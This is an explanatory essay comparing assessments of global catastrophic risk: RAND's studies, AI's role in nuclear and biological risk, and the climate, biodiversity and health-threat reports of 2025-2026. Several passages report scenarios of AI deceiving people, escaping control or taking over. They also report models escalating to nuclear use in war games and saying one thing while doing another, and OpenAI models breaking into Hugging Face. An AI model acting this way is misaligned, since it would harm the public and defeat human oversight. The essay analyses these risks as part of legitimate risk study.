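RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers the six hazards that the Act names: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Biodiversity loss has no chapter because Congress did not list it. The authors relied on published, unclassified research and asked the same questions about each hazard, such as what causes it, what it could do, how good the evidence is and whether the risk will change in the next decade.

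RAND's researchers sorted consequences into four kinds: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They did not want to count only deaths, because an event that killed relatively few people but brought society to a halt could also be a catastrophe.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Worst consequences | Risk over the next decade |
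|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Makes other catastrophes worse, destabilises society, may leave people powerless | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | About 3 km across: once in 10 million years | Possible extinction | Constant or decreasing |
| Climate change | 2 °C of warming likely, over 4 °C less than 1% | Deaths, failing ecosystems, slower growth | Increasing |
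| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Hundreds of millions killed directly, possibly billions indirectly | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No figure, but natural ones will become more common | Mass death and economic disruption | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | Once in about 15,000 years | Damage to the climate and ecosystems, then to society | Constant |

Only the asteroid and volcano figures come from a long physical record. They give about a 1 in 500 chance of a supereruption in the 30 years the Act covers, and about a 1 in 330,000 chance of an impact by an object 3 km across. Over a century, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.7%, and Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by one at 1 in 10,000. Together these imply that about one supereruption in 67 would be existential.

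The estimates of nuclear risk vary too widely to help a planner much. Willis and colleagues list other people's estimates, including Hellman's 1% a year, which they convert to about 54% by 2100, and the tournament's much lower figures for extinction. They misstate Ord's figure of 0.1% as 0.01%. The climate figures are easier to misread. Willis and colleagues expect 2 °C of warming to be catastrophic for some regions but not for the world, and they think a global climate catastrophe by 2050 is unlikely.

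### Why RAND gave no ranking

Willis and colleagues decided against comparing the hazards by multiplying probability by consequence, because several have too little evidence to support a probability. Experts can sometimes estimate one where data are missing, but the team doubted this would work for dangers as new or poorly understood as AI. They also thought a single number would hide more than it revealed, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, whereas a nuclear war depends on decisions nobody has made yet.

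They were even less sure of what happens after a disaster. They had high confidence that humanity can recover from events short of a catastrophe, medium confidence in what is known about recovery from a catastrophe, and low confidence in what is known about how a catastrophe leads to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction. A ranking by existential risk depends heavily on those later steps.

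A ranking would also have required Willis and colleagues to take sides on ethics, above all on how to weigh future lives against harms that are already happening. They wanted to give advice that people with different views could accept.

RAND placed the hazards on a chart by how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence is, rather than ranking them. It recommends that governments make detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and fund research where it is not. This is sensible for hazards that change slowly but less suitable for AI, which may become dangerous before the research is finished.

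### Why the change in AI risk was unclear

The team concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising overall and would probably keep rising. Nuclear arsenals were growing while arms control weakened, and greenhouse gases were still accumulating. Travel and contact with wild animals were spreading disease, and biotechnology was making deliberate attacks easier, but better vaccines and detection made the net change in pandemic risk uncertain. Only the risks from the two natural hazards were steady or falling. The risk from asteroids was falling because governments are getting better at finding and deflecting them.

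In a table, Willis and colleagues marked AI risk as increasing, but they wrote in the same chapter that the uncertainties were too large to determine the change with any confidence. The two statements are compatible if they expected the risk to rise but could not tell by how much. AI was becoming more capable and more widely used, but the effect on risk depended on safety work, regulation and how far people trusted the systems, none of which the team could predict. AI might also reduce some of the other dangers.

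Surveys did not settle the matter either. Willis and colleagues cite polls in which AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that people who give such figures mean different things by "doom", and only some mean literal extinction.

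In 2024 the team saw no compelling evidence that AI could take over from humanity within 30 years, and described such scenarios as thought exercises. That judgement is now harder to defend. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities". The same month RAND published a paper on American strategy for superintelligence. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* reports that a growing number of experts now think superintelligence is possible. OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face. Evidence was scarce in 2024 partly because few systems were capable enough to study, though these later events do not show that a takeover is coming.

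### Could AI kill everyone with existing means?

RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, addresses a narrower question. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, says that he and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were all sceptical that AI could cause extinction. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread, and then tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

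The nuclear route failed the test because the team thought some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Calculations in RAND's 2024 assessment help explain why. If 50 small nuclear weapons hit each city of more than ten million people, the worst case is about 165 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs produced 750 million to 2,500 million tonnes. Covering all the world's land in lethal fallout would take about 60,000 one-megaton explosions at ground level, and most existing weapons are far smaller. The soot comparison is only partly reassuring, because nobody knows how much less soot than the asteroid produced would be enough to kill everyone.

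The team found engineered disease more worrying. They judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread it quickly around the world. But even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them too.

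Vermeer's team thought that people could survive faster warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI that spread production over 30 years would need to make around ten million tonnes a year without anyone stopping it. Scientists routinely measure such gases in the air, so hiding the factories would not conceal the production.

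The team therefore found two routes that they could not rule out, and Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI is not an absurd idea. He also thinks that none of the routes could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough
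- the ability to keep operating once the people who maintained it were dead

The attempt would fail if any one of these four were missing. How unlikely that makes extinction depends on whether the four tend to occur together. If each had an independent 30% chance, the chance of all four would be 0.8%. But an AI that is very good at persuasion and planning would find it easier to gain control of factories and arrange its own maintenance. If the objective had a 30% chance, and each of the other three had an 80% chance once it was present, the combined chance would be about 15%. Vermeer's team gave no probabilities, and these are invented to show how two people can accept the same list of requirements but disagree about the danger.

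Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that the study starts in the wrong place. Once an AI has taken control from humanity, the Observatory expects killing people to be the easy part, pointing to past genocides carried out with simple technology. The AI would also have no reason to hurry, since it could keep control for billions of years. This is a good reply to the objection that isolated communities might survive, because the AI would only have to find them eventually. The paper says much less about how an AI would gain such control, which is the step most sceptics doubt.

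Vermeer's team counted only extinction, so they also left out futures in which an AI takes permanent control and lets people live. Even if RAND's two studies are right that killing everyone is hard, they cannot show that the existential risk from AI is low.

Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter control of the strongest greenhouse gases, and better monitoring for pandemics, all of which would help whether or not an AI was involved. He also recommends more AI safety research. He does not want to halt AI development, because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up for an uncertain danger.

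### AI in nuclear decisions

Willis and colleagues describe three ways AI could make nuclear war more likely without having goals of its own. The simplest, which they consider the least likely, is that a badly designed system launches a weapon nobody meant to use. A more likely one is that a system advising a leader wrongly reports an incoming attack, because of a fault or enemy tampering, and the leader retaliates. The third is that a government attacks because it is overconfident that AI and better sensors will let it find and destroy all of its rival's weapons in one strike.

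The usual safeguard is to keep a human in charge of the final decision, as the head of the American nuclear forces has promised to do. This works against the first of these dangers but only partly against the other two. Willis and colleagues note that people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right, a well-documented habit first studied in aviation. Warning of a missile attack probably gives a leader no more than tens of minutes, which leaves little time to check a computer's output.

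Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave under this kind of pressure. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

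At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, even when it was losing badly, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no set end, but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

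The 95% should not be read as a forecast, because the simulations put no lives at risk and the models may have treated them as games to win. Kennedy and Khrushchev were also frightened in 1962, and the programs in these games had no reason to be. The results matter more for AI as an adviser than as a decision-maker, since no government proposes to let a language model decide on nuclear use. A leader who asked such a system for options in a crisis might get a confident case for escalation. The effect of deadlines is especially relevant because real nuclear crises have them.

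### AI and engineered disease

Willis and colleagues expected AI to raise the risk of a deliberate pandemic mainly by making specialist knowledge available to more people. They noted that this matters only to the extent that a lack of knowledge is what stops attackers. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) has since tested part of this in a randomised trial. Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of basic biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use mid-2025 AI models, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks.

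The trial is better evidence than a written quiz because it measures what people can do with their hands. It is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, since only around nine people finished and a moderate benefit could therefore have gone unnoticed. The models tested are now more than a year old. The trial also cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and could gain more from advice. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 forecasts covered epidemics caused by anyone, including people with such training.

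### A race as a cause of war

AI could also contribute to a war before anyone uses it in one. Willis and colleagues worry that military AI, such as systems built to deceive an enemy, will intensify an arms race and destroy trust between governments. A race for superintelligence adds a stronger motive for war, because a country that expects its rival to win the race may decide to fight while it still can.

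Suppose a government expects a national loss of 40 from war now and 100 from permanent domination by a rival. If it sees a 30% chance that waiting will lead to domination, the expected loss from waiting is 30, so it stays at peace. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected loss rises to 50 and war looks like the better choice. This can happen even if the technology doesn't work, as long as the government believes it will.

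But a government could lose everything in a war between nuclear powers, so waiting looks better at almost any odds. Rivals have also tended to copy each other's advances quickly, so permanent domination may be unlikely. The first calculation would still apply to a limited attack, such as the strikes on data centres that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose as a deterrent, if its planners thought they could keep it limited. RAND's superintelligence paper examines how the United States can secure a geopolitical advantage as well as cope with the uncertainty. A rival could see the pursuit of that advantage as the threat it has to prevent.

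### Which row of the table?

AI can amplify existing dangers by giving a false warning, helping a terrorist or provoking a war. It is a separate danger in a misalignment catastrophe, in which a system with its own goals escapes human control. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science*, lists malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control as different risks. Willis and colleagues mostly present AI as an amplifier, which they compare to petrol on a fire, but their chart has separate entries for AI's effects on existing risks and for an AI with the wrong goals.

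A ranking can depend on which of these counts as "AI". In the example below, the probabilities are invented and no two of the events happen together.

| Existential catastrophe | Probability this century | Filed by what does the damage | Filed under AI only if people lose control of it | Filed under AI whenever AI contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war without AI | 0.2% | Nuclear | Nuclear | Nuclear |
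| Nuclear war after an AI error or an AI race | 0.2% | Nuclear | Nuclear | AI |
| Disease engineered without AI | 1% | Disease | Disease | Disease |
| Disease engineered by people with AI's help | 1% | Disease | Disease | AI |
| Disease released by an AI beyond human control | 1% | Disease | AI | AI |
| Permanent AI control without extinction | 2% | AI | AI | AI |
| Resulting order | 5.4% in total | Disease 3%, AI 2%, nuclear 0.4% | AI 3%, disease 2%, nuclear 0.4% | AI 4.2%, disease 1%, nuclear 0.2% |

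The total is the same each time, but AI's share ranges from 2% to 4.2%, and disease drops from first place to second. Ord's figure of 1 in 10 for AI is closest to the middle method because it is mainly about loss of control. RAND's 2025 study also uses that method, since it treats a pandemic caused by a hostile AI as a case of extinction by AI. Much of the 2024 assessment is closer to the first method, so its nuclear and pandemic chapters don't cover the same risks as the corresponding categories in Ord's table.

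The last method attributes too much of the risk to AI if some of the same disasters would have happened anyway. If half of the people who engineered a disease with AI's help could have done it without AI, then AI added 0.5 percentage points, not 1. Removing AI would then lower the total by 3.7 points instead of 4.2. A government would need the smaller figure to decide how much to spend on controlling AI.

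Some critics think the separate danger of a rogue AI gets too much attention. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)* argues that a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, and observes that the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* needed no intelligence, only a tape with instructions for when to explode. These are good reasons to worry about what people connect AI to and who gets to use it, but they don't show that loss of control is the smaller existential risk, because a danger that arrives later can still be worse if nobody can recover from it.

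The choice of row also affects what a government does. Willis and colleagues list stockpiles of food and medicine as ways to recover from a nuclear war, but mark recovery from an AI catastrophe as "not applicable" because nobody knows what one would look like. If AI causes harm by setting off a nuclear war or a pandemic, the same stockpiles also protect against AI. They would do little after a loss of control of AI, which a government can only try to prevent.

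## Climate change and biodiversity loss in the assessments of 2025 and 2026

Toby Ord put the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 and gave no separate figure for biodiversity loss, which RAND left out. Three assessments from 2025 and 2026 give both dangers much more prominence. A Swedish foundation treats a stable climate and healthy ecosystems as the basis for managing other risks. The British government describes ecosystem collapse as a threat to national security. A group of actuaries, who measure risk for insurers and pension funds, rates catastrophic warming by 2050 as highly likely. Ord estimated the chance that humanity never recovers, whereas these assessments mostly concern how much damage is coming and how soon.

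### Why the Earth system comes first

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. The Foundation calls these today's most threatening risks to human life but does not rank them by probability. For each risk, the report gives a short overview of the danger, its causes and what governments are doing about it, followed by a specialist's more detailed discussion of one aspect.

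Julian Cribb, an Australian science writer, praises the report in *The greatest danger is not war*, published in Pearls and Irritations, but objects that its list of five leaves out pandemics, chemical pollution, overpopulation, overconsumption and disinformation. The omission of pandemics is the hardest to defend, because Ord ranks engineered pandemics second only to AI among the known dangers. The report's chapter on AI covers how armed forces use AI but not the risk of people losing control of a superintelligence, so it is narrower than the AI entry in most rankings.

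The five risks follow a chapter on the Earth system, the linked physical, chemical and biological processes that regulate climate, water and nutrients. In it, Fatima Denton and Johan Rockström argue that the conditions of the past 12,000 years, a period called the Holocene, are the only ones known to support human development. Damage to them already threatens food, water and energy supplies and makes disease, displacement and conflict more likely, so governments will find every other danger harder to manage if the Earth system becomes unstable. Clearing land, overusing water and destroying species could destabilise it even if governments cut emissions enough to meet their climate targets.

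Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and only the last 12,000 or so fall in the Holocene. Our ancestors lived through ice ages, but in small numbers and without farms. The point about leaving the Holocene therefore gives reason to fear for agriculture and everything that depends on it, including civilisation, but not to expect extinction. The rest of the argument describes climate change as a risk factor for other catastrophes. A stable climate would make some wars less likely, but it would not stop a false missile warning or a misaligned AI.

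Denton and Rockström also have a professional interest in the subject. They co-chair the Earth Commission, an international group of scientists. Its *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) discloses that the Foundation helps to fund the Commission.

The Global Challenges Foundation compares how climate risks and asteroids are handled. In January 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. Because this was above an agreed threshold of 1%, the United Nations formally warned all its member states, and a group of 20 space agencies began to track the asteroid. The estimate peaked at 3.1% and had fallen to 0.004% by late February. No such procedure exists for a collapse of the AMOC, the system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north, although the Foundation considers a collapse far more likely.

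The asteroid was only about 60 metres across and could have caused severe damage up to 80 km from where it hit. Governments therefore have a formal alarm for a much smaller disaster than the loss of the AMOC. This is partly because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, and in 2022 NASA showed that it could change one by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid. But nobody can calculate the date an ocean current will fail, and preventing that failure would take decades of lower emissions.

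### From emissions to famine and war

Carbon dioxide makes up about three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions and comes mostly from energy and transport. Livestock, fertiliser and waste add methane and nitrous oxide. Clearing forests and draining wetlands have caused roughly a fifth of past emissions and leave fewer plants to take carbon out of the air.

The year 2024 was 1.55 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, although longer-term average warming is still nearer 1.3 °C. In 2022, *Climate Endgame* put likely warming by 2100 at 2.1 °C to 3.9 °C on the world's path at the time, and at about 2.4 °C if countries kept their promises for 2030. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025) cites a newer scenario, used by central banks, in which current policies lead to 3 °C of warming by 2100.

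The climate could respond more strongly than these projections assume. *Climate Endgame* gives a best estimate of 3 °C for the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and an 18% chance of more than 4.5 °C. The University of Exeter (2026) adds that air pollution offsets about 0.5 °C of warming by reflecting sunlight, so cleaner air will make the planet hotter.

Warming can also push parts of the Earth system past tipping points, beyond which they shift into a new state and may not return. Scientists recognise more than 20 systems that could tip, and warm-water coral reefs have already reached their threshold. One change can set off another. For example, meltwater from Greenland makes the North Atlantic less dense, which can weaken the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), and a weaker AMOC can dry out parts of the Amazon.

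In the Amazon, warming adds to the damage from logging and farming. Warming alone would probably turn much of the forest into savannah at 3 °C to 5 °C. Trust and colleagues explain that 1.5 °C to 2 °C could be enough if people also cleared 20% to 25% of the forest. People have already cleared about 17%. The forest holds more carbon than the world emits in 15 years, so its loss would cause further warming.

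Climate change could cause mass death most directly by reducing the food supply. In the four largest maize-growing regions, the chance of losing more than 10% of production in a given year rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. Even at 2 °C, there is about an even chance of at least one such loss in a decade. If the AMOC shut down and the world warmed by 2.5 °C, the land suitable for growing wheat and maize would shrink by about half.

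Heat would also make some places very hard to live in. About 30 million people now live where the annual average temperature is above 29 °C. *Climate Endgame* projects that, if emissions are fairly high and the population grows rapidly, about two billion people will live in such places by around 2070, many of them in countries that are already unstable. Some would move, which could cause conflict elsewhere.

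The whole sequence happened on a small scale in 2010, when heat, drought and fires destroyed 17% of Russia's wheat harvest and Russia banned exports. World prices rose sharply, and poverty and unrest increased in countries such as Egypt and Tunisia. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) calls this one of many causes of the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began soon afterwards. There is good evidence for each step up to local wars and the fall of governments, but not for any later steps.

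### How much attention do the worst cases deserve?

*Climate Endgame* argues that scientists have neglected warming of 3 °C or more. Text searches found that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, mention such temperatures less often than their likelihood would justify. Research has concentrated on 1.5 °C and 2 °C because governments agreed to aim for those limits and because many climate scientists prefer to avoid sounding alarmist.

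The paper gives four reasons to worry about extreme climate change. Changes in climate contributed to the collapse of some past societies and to all five major mass extinctions in the fossil record. Warming could directly trigger other disasters, such as war or epidemics. Shortages, debts and political crises could combine until many systems failed at once. Finally, a damaged climate could prevent people from recovering from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

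Some of the worst physical possibilities are very speculative. In one simulation, high concentrations of carbon dioxide broke up the low clouds that cool the oceans, which added about 8 °C of warming. The paper treats human extinction as a possibility that needs research and gives it no probability. Ancient extinctions are also an uncertain guide to human survival, because the animals that died could not store grain, irrigate fields or build shelters.

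In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agree that scientists should study catastrophic climate outcomes but deny that scientists neglect them. They say the IPCC already gives too much prominence to extreme scenarios, particularly RCP8.5, in which emissions keep rising steeply. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answer in *Reply to Burgess et al* that catastrophic risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

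Both sides can be right, because many researchers have used RCP8.5 to simulate temperatures and rainfall, while few have studied how such a climate might bring down governments or food systems. *Climate Endgame* accepts that cheap renewable energy may keep future emissions below that scenario. Lower emissions make the worst cases less likely, but they do not remove uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds.

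### From lost species to lost harvests

Species are going extinct tens to hundreds of times faster than they did on average over the past ten million years. Monitored populations of wild animals shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2020. This average can give a population of ten animals as much weight as one of ten thousand, so it does not mean that 73% of wild animals have gone.

People depend on ecosystems in several ways, and each can fail differently. Without pollinators, farmers would grow far fewer fruits and vegetables. Soil loss affects staple crops too. *Planetary Solvency* (Jones, Bedenham and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the actuaries' report of 2025, cites an estimate that degraded soil already costs farmers in the American corn belt $2.8 billion a year. When coral reefs die, fish lose the places where they breed and shelter, and coastal communities lose food and income.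 When people clear large forests, farms far beyond them may get less rain.

Damaged ecosystems can also spread disease, which makes biodiversity loss a risk factor for pandemics. About 70% of new infectious diseases come from animals, and clearing forests and trading wildlife bring people into closer contact with animals.

Local collapses have already happened. The Aral Sea in Central Asia, once the world's fourth-largest lake, shrank by 90% after Soviet planners diverted its rivers to irrigate crops. This ruined the region's fisheries and its people's health, but people there could still get food from elsewhere. In Central America, a fungus wiped out many farmers' coffee harvests between 2012 and 2014 and, by some estimates, displaced 373,000 people. A global collapse would require many such failures close together, or the failure of places that feed much of the world.

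Several failures could happen at once. The UK government considers it likely that major ecosystems would collapse at around the same time, because they share causes such as warming and their decline worsens one another. The food supply is also concentrated, with ten producers (counting the European Union as one) growing over 80% of the world's wheat and four companies handling more than three-quarters of the grain trade. Jones and colleagues warn that no technology could replace lost services such as pollination and flood protection on the scale required.

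Even so, nobody has found the convincing route to extinction that Ord looked for. To cause extinction, biodiversity loss would have to make farming, fishing and herding impossible in every region, even though a shrinking population would need less food. It is easier to imagine biodiversity loss leaving humanity permanently smaller and poorer.

### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 Rockström and his colleagues proposed safe limits for human pressure on nine processes that keep the planet stable. The nine are climate change, biodiversity loss, land use, fresh water, the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser, ocean acidification, synthetic chemicals and plastics, airborne particles, and the ozone layer.

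| Year | Boundaries assessed | Boundaries crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7 | 3 |
| 2015 | 7 | 4 |
| 2023 | 9 | 6 |
| 2025 | 9 | 7 |

Ocean acidification was the most recent of the nine planetary boundaries to be crossed, and only airborne particles and the ozone layer remain within their limits. The number crossed rose partly because conditions got worse and partly because scientists learned to measure more of the boundaries.

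Scientists often place boundaries near suspected tipping points to leave a margin for error, so a process can cross its boundary without having collapsed. Denton and Rockström stress that the Earth still absorbs much of the damage people do, and they think we could return within the limits by mid-century or later. That would require halving emissions every decade and restoring land and oceans. The seven crossed boundaries are good evidence that the danger is growing, but nobody can calculate a probability of societal collapse from them.

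### Britain's security assessment

The British government published its assessment in January 2026, three months late. According to The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds*, it did so after a freedom of information request, and officials had reportedly held the document back for being too negative.

The assessment uses the methods of intelligence analysis, which rate the likelihood of an event separately from confidence in the judgement. "Highly likely", for example, means a probability of 80% to 90%, and "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%. The confidence rating reflects how good the evidence is. The UK government has high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a path to collapse if present trends continue, but only moderate confidence that the effects are likely to include conflict, migration and economic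 insecurity.

Confidence is lower still about dates. For each ecosystem below, the assessment sees a "realistic possibility" that collapse will begin from the year shown.

| Ecosystem | Possible start | Time to change fully | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs, South-East Asia | 2030 | 10 years | Medium |
| Himalayas | 2030 | 50 to 1,000 years | Medium |
| Boreal (northern) forests, Russia and Canada | 2030 | 40 to 100 years | Low |
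| Mangroves, South-East Asia | 2050 | Uncertain | Medium |
| Amazon rainforest | 2050 | 50 to 100 years | Low |
| Congo rainforest | 2050 | Uncertain | Low |

These dates are easy to misread, because an Amazon collapse that began in 2050 would not finish until at least 2100. The ratings are also slightly inconsistent, since the document's summary gives low confidence for the reefs and mangroves as well. The government consulted 81 experts, but they voted on which features of an ecosystem matter most to Britain, such as the number of people its loss would affect, and not on the chance of collapse.

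Food is the government's main concern. Britain imports 40% of its food and could not maintain its people's present diets without imports. The government thinks that, without much better preparation, Britain would be "unlikely" (a 25% to 35% chance) to keep its food supply secure if collapsing ecosystems made countries compete for food.

The government describes its assessment as a "reasonable worst case" for planning. Planners have good reason to prepare for a bad outcome that may not happen, but such an assessment does not show the most likely global outcome.

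### The actuaries' scale of ruin

Insurers in Europe must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years. In *The risk of climate ruin*, Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016) proposed treating the climate similarly, by first deciding how much risk of the very worst outcome society will accept. Trust and colleagues contrast the insurers' 0.5% yearly chance of failure with the carbon emission limits governments commonly use, which give only about an even chance of keeping warming to the intended level.

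The insurers' standard would be far too lax for civilisation, because it allows about a 39% chance of failure over a century. That may be acceptable for one insurer, because its customers can go to another.

Trust and colleagues rate possible damage on five levels.

| Rating | Loss of economic output | Deaths | Warming by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1% or more | Over 80 million | Below 1.5 °C, with limited overshoot |
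| Severe | 5% or more | Over 400 million | 1.5 °C, after overshoot |
| Decimation | 10% or more | Over 800 million | Limited to 2 °C |
| Catastrophic | 25% or more | Over 2 billion | 2 °C or more |
| Extreme | 50% or more | Over 4 billion | 3 °C or more |

They rate catastrophic warming by 2050 as highly likely, which on their scale means a probability of at least 90%. For nature, they rate catastrophic damage as at least likely (60% or more) and extreme damage as possible (40% to 60%). For the economy, they rate decimation or catastrophic losses as only possible.

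The actuaries rate each column of the table separately, so readers can't combine the columns to conclude that two billion deaths are highly likely by 2050. The actuaries note that today's climate is already "severe" while deaths and economic losses are still "limited". They do not rate future deaths, because so few researchers have studied how many people these dangers could kill.

The rating for catastrophic warming is plausible, because at the recent rate of 0.26 °C per decade, warming would rise from 1.3 °C to about 2 °C by 2050. The actuaries also rate extreme warming (3 °C by 2050) as possible to likely, which is much harder to accept. The planet would have to warm at more than twice the recent rate, and the central banks' scenario does not reach 3 °C until 2100.

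Their economic argument is stronger. Estimates of the output lost at 3 °C of warming range from 2% to 44%, and the lowest estimate leaves out 87% of the economy on the assumption that climate change will barely affect it. Many estimates also exclude tipping points, migration and war. Trust and colleagues compare this to assessing the risk of the *Titanic* hitting an iceberg without considering that the ship might sink.

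Another of their figures, the loss of half the world's output between 2070 and 2090, comes from reverse stress testing, in which analysts start from a failure and look for circumstances that could cause it. The method is useful for finding weaknesses, but it is a poor way to estimate how likely they are to cause a disaster.

### High expected harm, low extinction risk

One argument for ranking climate change and biodiversity loss near the top is that the damage has already started and will almost certainly get worse. Tropical forests can partly grow back, but reefs and Himalayan glaciers are much harder to restore, and the loss of a species is permanent. As with nuclear war, the expected harm can be very large even if human extinction is unlikely.

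The 2022 forecasting tournament allows a rough comparison with AI. Applied to today's population, the superforecasters' estimates imply at least 44 million expected deaths from AI this century, counting both extinction and smaller catastrophes, and the AI experts' estimates imply at least 310 million. If climate and ecological damage had a 10% chance of killing 800 million people, the expected toll would be 80 million, which is higher than the superforecasters' figure for AI and much lower than the experts'.

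Ranking the threats by extinction risk gives a different order. About one in 26 disasters causing that same damage would have to kill everyone to match the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. That is hard to believe when nobody can describe how it would happen. People would have decades to change crops, move and reduce emissions, and some regions would remain habitable. RAND's 2025 study reached a similar conclusion about warming from carbon dioxide.

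Slow disasters are also easy to undercount. The tournament's five-year limit on how long a catastrophe can last could exclude a famine that killed a billion people over half a century. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive this century has little reason to consider those deaths less important because they were slow. Ord gives most weight to whether humanity can recover, so he has a reason to rank them lower.

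A defender of the high ranking can reply that nobody has found a route to extinction because few people have looked. This is somewhat persuasive for indirect routes, such as war between nuclear powers over food and water. It is less so for warming and species loss acting alone, because scientists have studied both for decades and in far more detail than superintelligence.

Another defence from Trust and colleagues is that prudent governments should start from the highest estimate of economic loss and lower it only when the evidence allows. That is sensible when deciding how much protection to buy against a single danger, but a ranking would have to apply the same rule to every danger, and the highest estimates of extinction risk from AI are far above any for climate change. A fair comparison of expected harm needs a central estimate for each danger, and the actuaries found too little research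 to offer one for deaths from climate change and ecological collapse.

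## The Lancet Commission of 2026: seventeen threats measured in lost years of health

In October 2026, a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* published estimates of the harm from climate change, nuclear war, malicious use of AI and 14 other threats, all measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. The Commission estimated that, compared with acting on nuclear war, acting on obesity could save about two and a half times as many healthy years, and limiting climate change about a fifth as many.

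### From hundreds of candidates to seventeen

*The Lancet* announced the Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health in December 2022. Its chairs are Natalia Kanem, who then led the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Down To Earth's *Lancet’s new commission aims to tackle potential public health threats* reported that the Commission's recommendations were due in 2024. IHME's announcement (2022) listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body weight and drug-resistant infections, as well as other threats that might emerge, but did not name AI or nuclear war. The Commission had 35 members according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, or 37 according to Internazionale's *Minacce esistenziali* (2026).

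The commissioners considered hundreds of possible threats and kept those that met three criteria, listed in HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία*. A threat had to be capable of causing at least a billion DALYs by 2100, researchers had to have enough data to model it, and policy had to have a realistic chance of reducing it.

Asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory end humanity, but the commissioners left them out as too unlikely this century. For supervolcanoes, arithmetic supports that decision. RAND's rate of one supereruption about every 15,000 years gives a 0.5% chance of one by 2100. If each death meant the loss of 40 healthy years, the eruption would have to kill five billion people for its expected loss to reach a billion DALYs.

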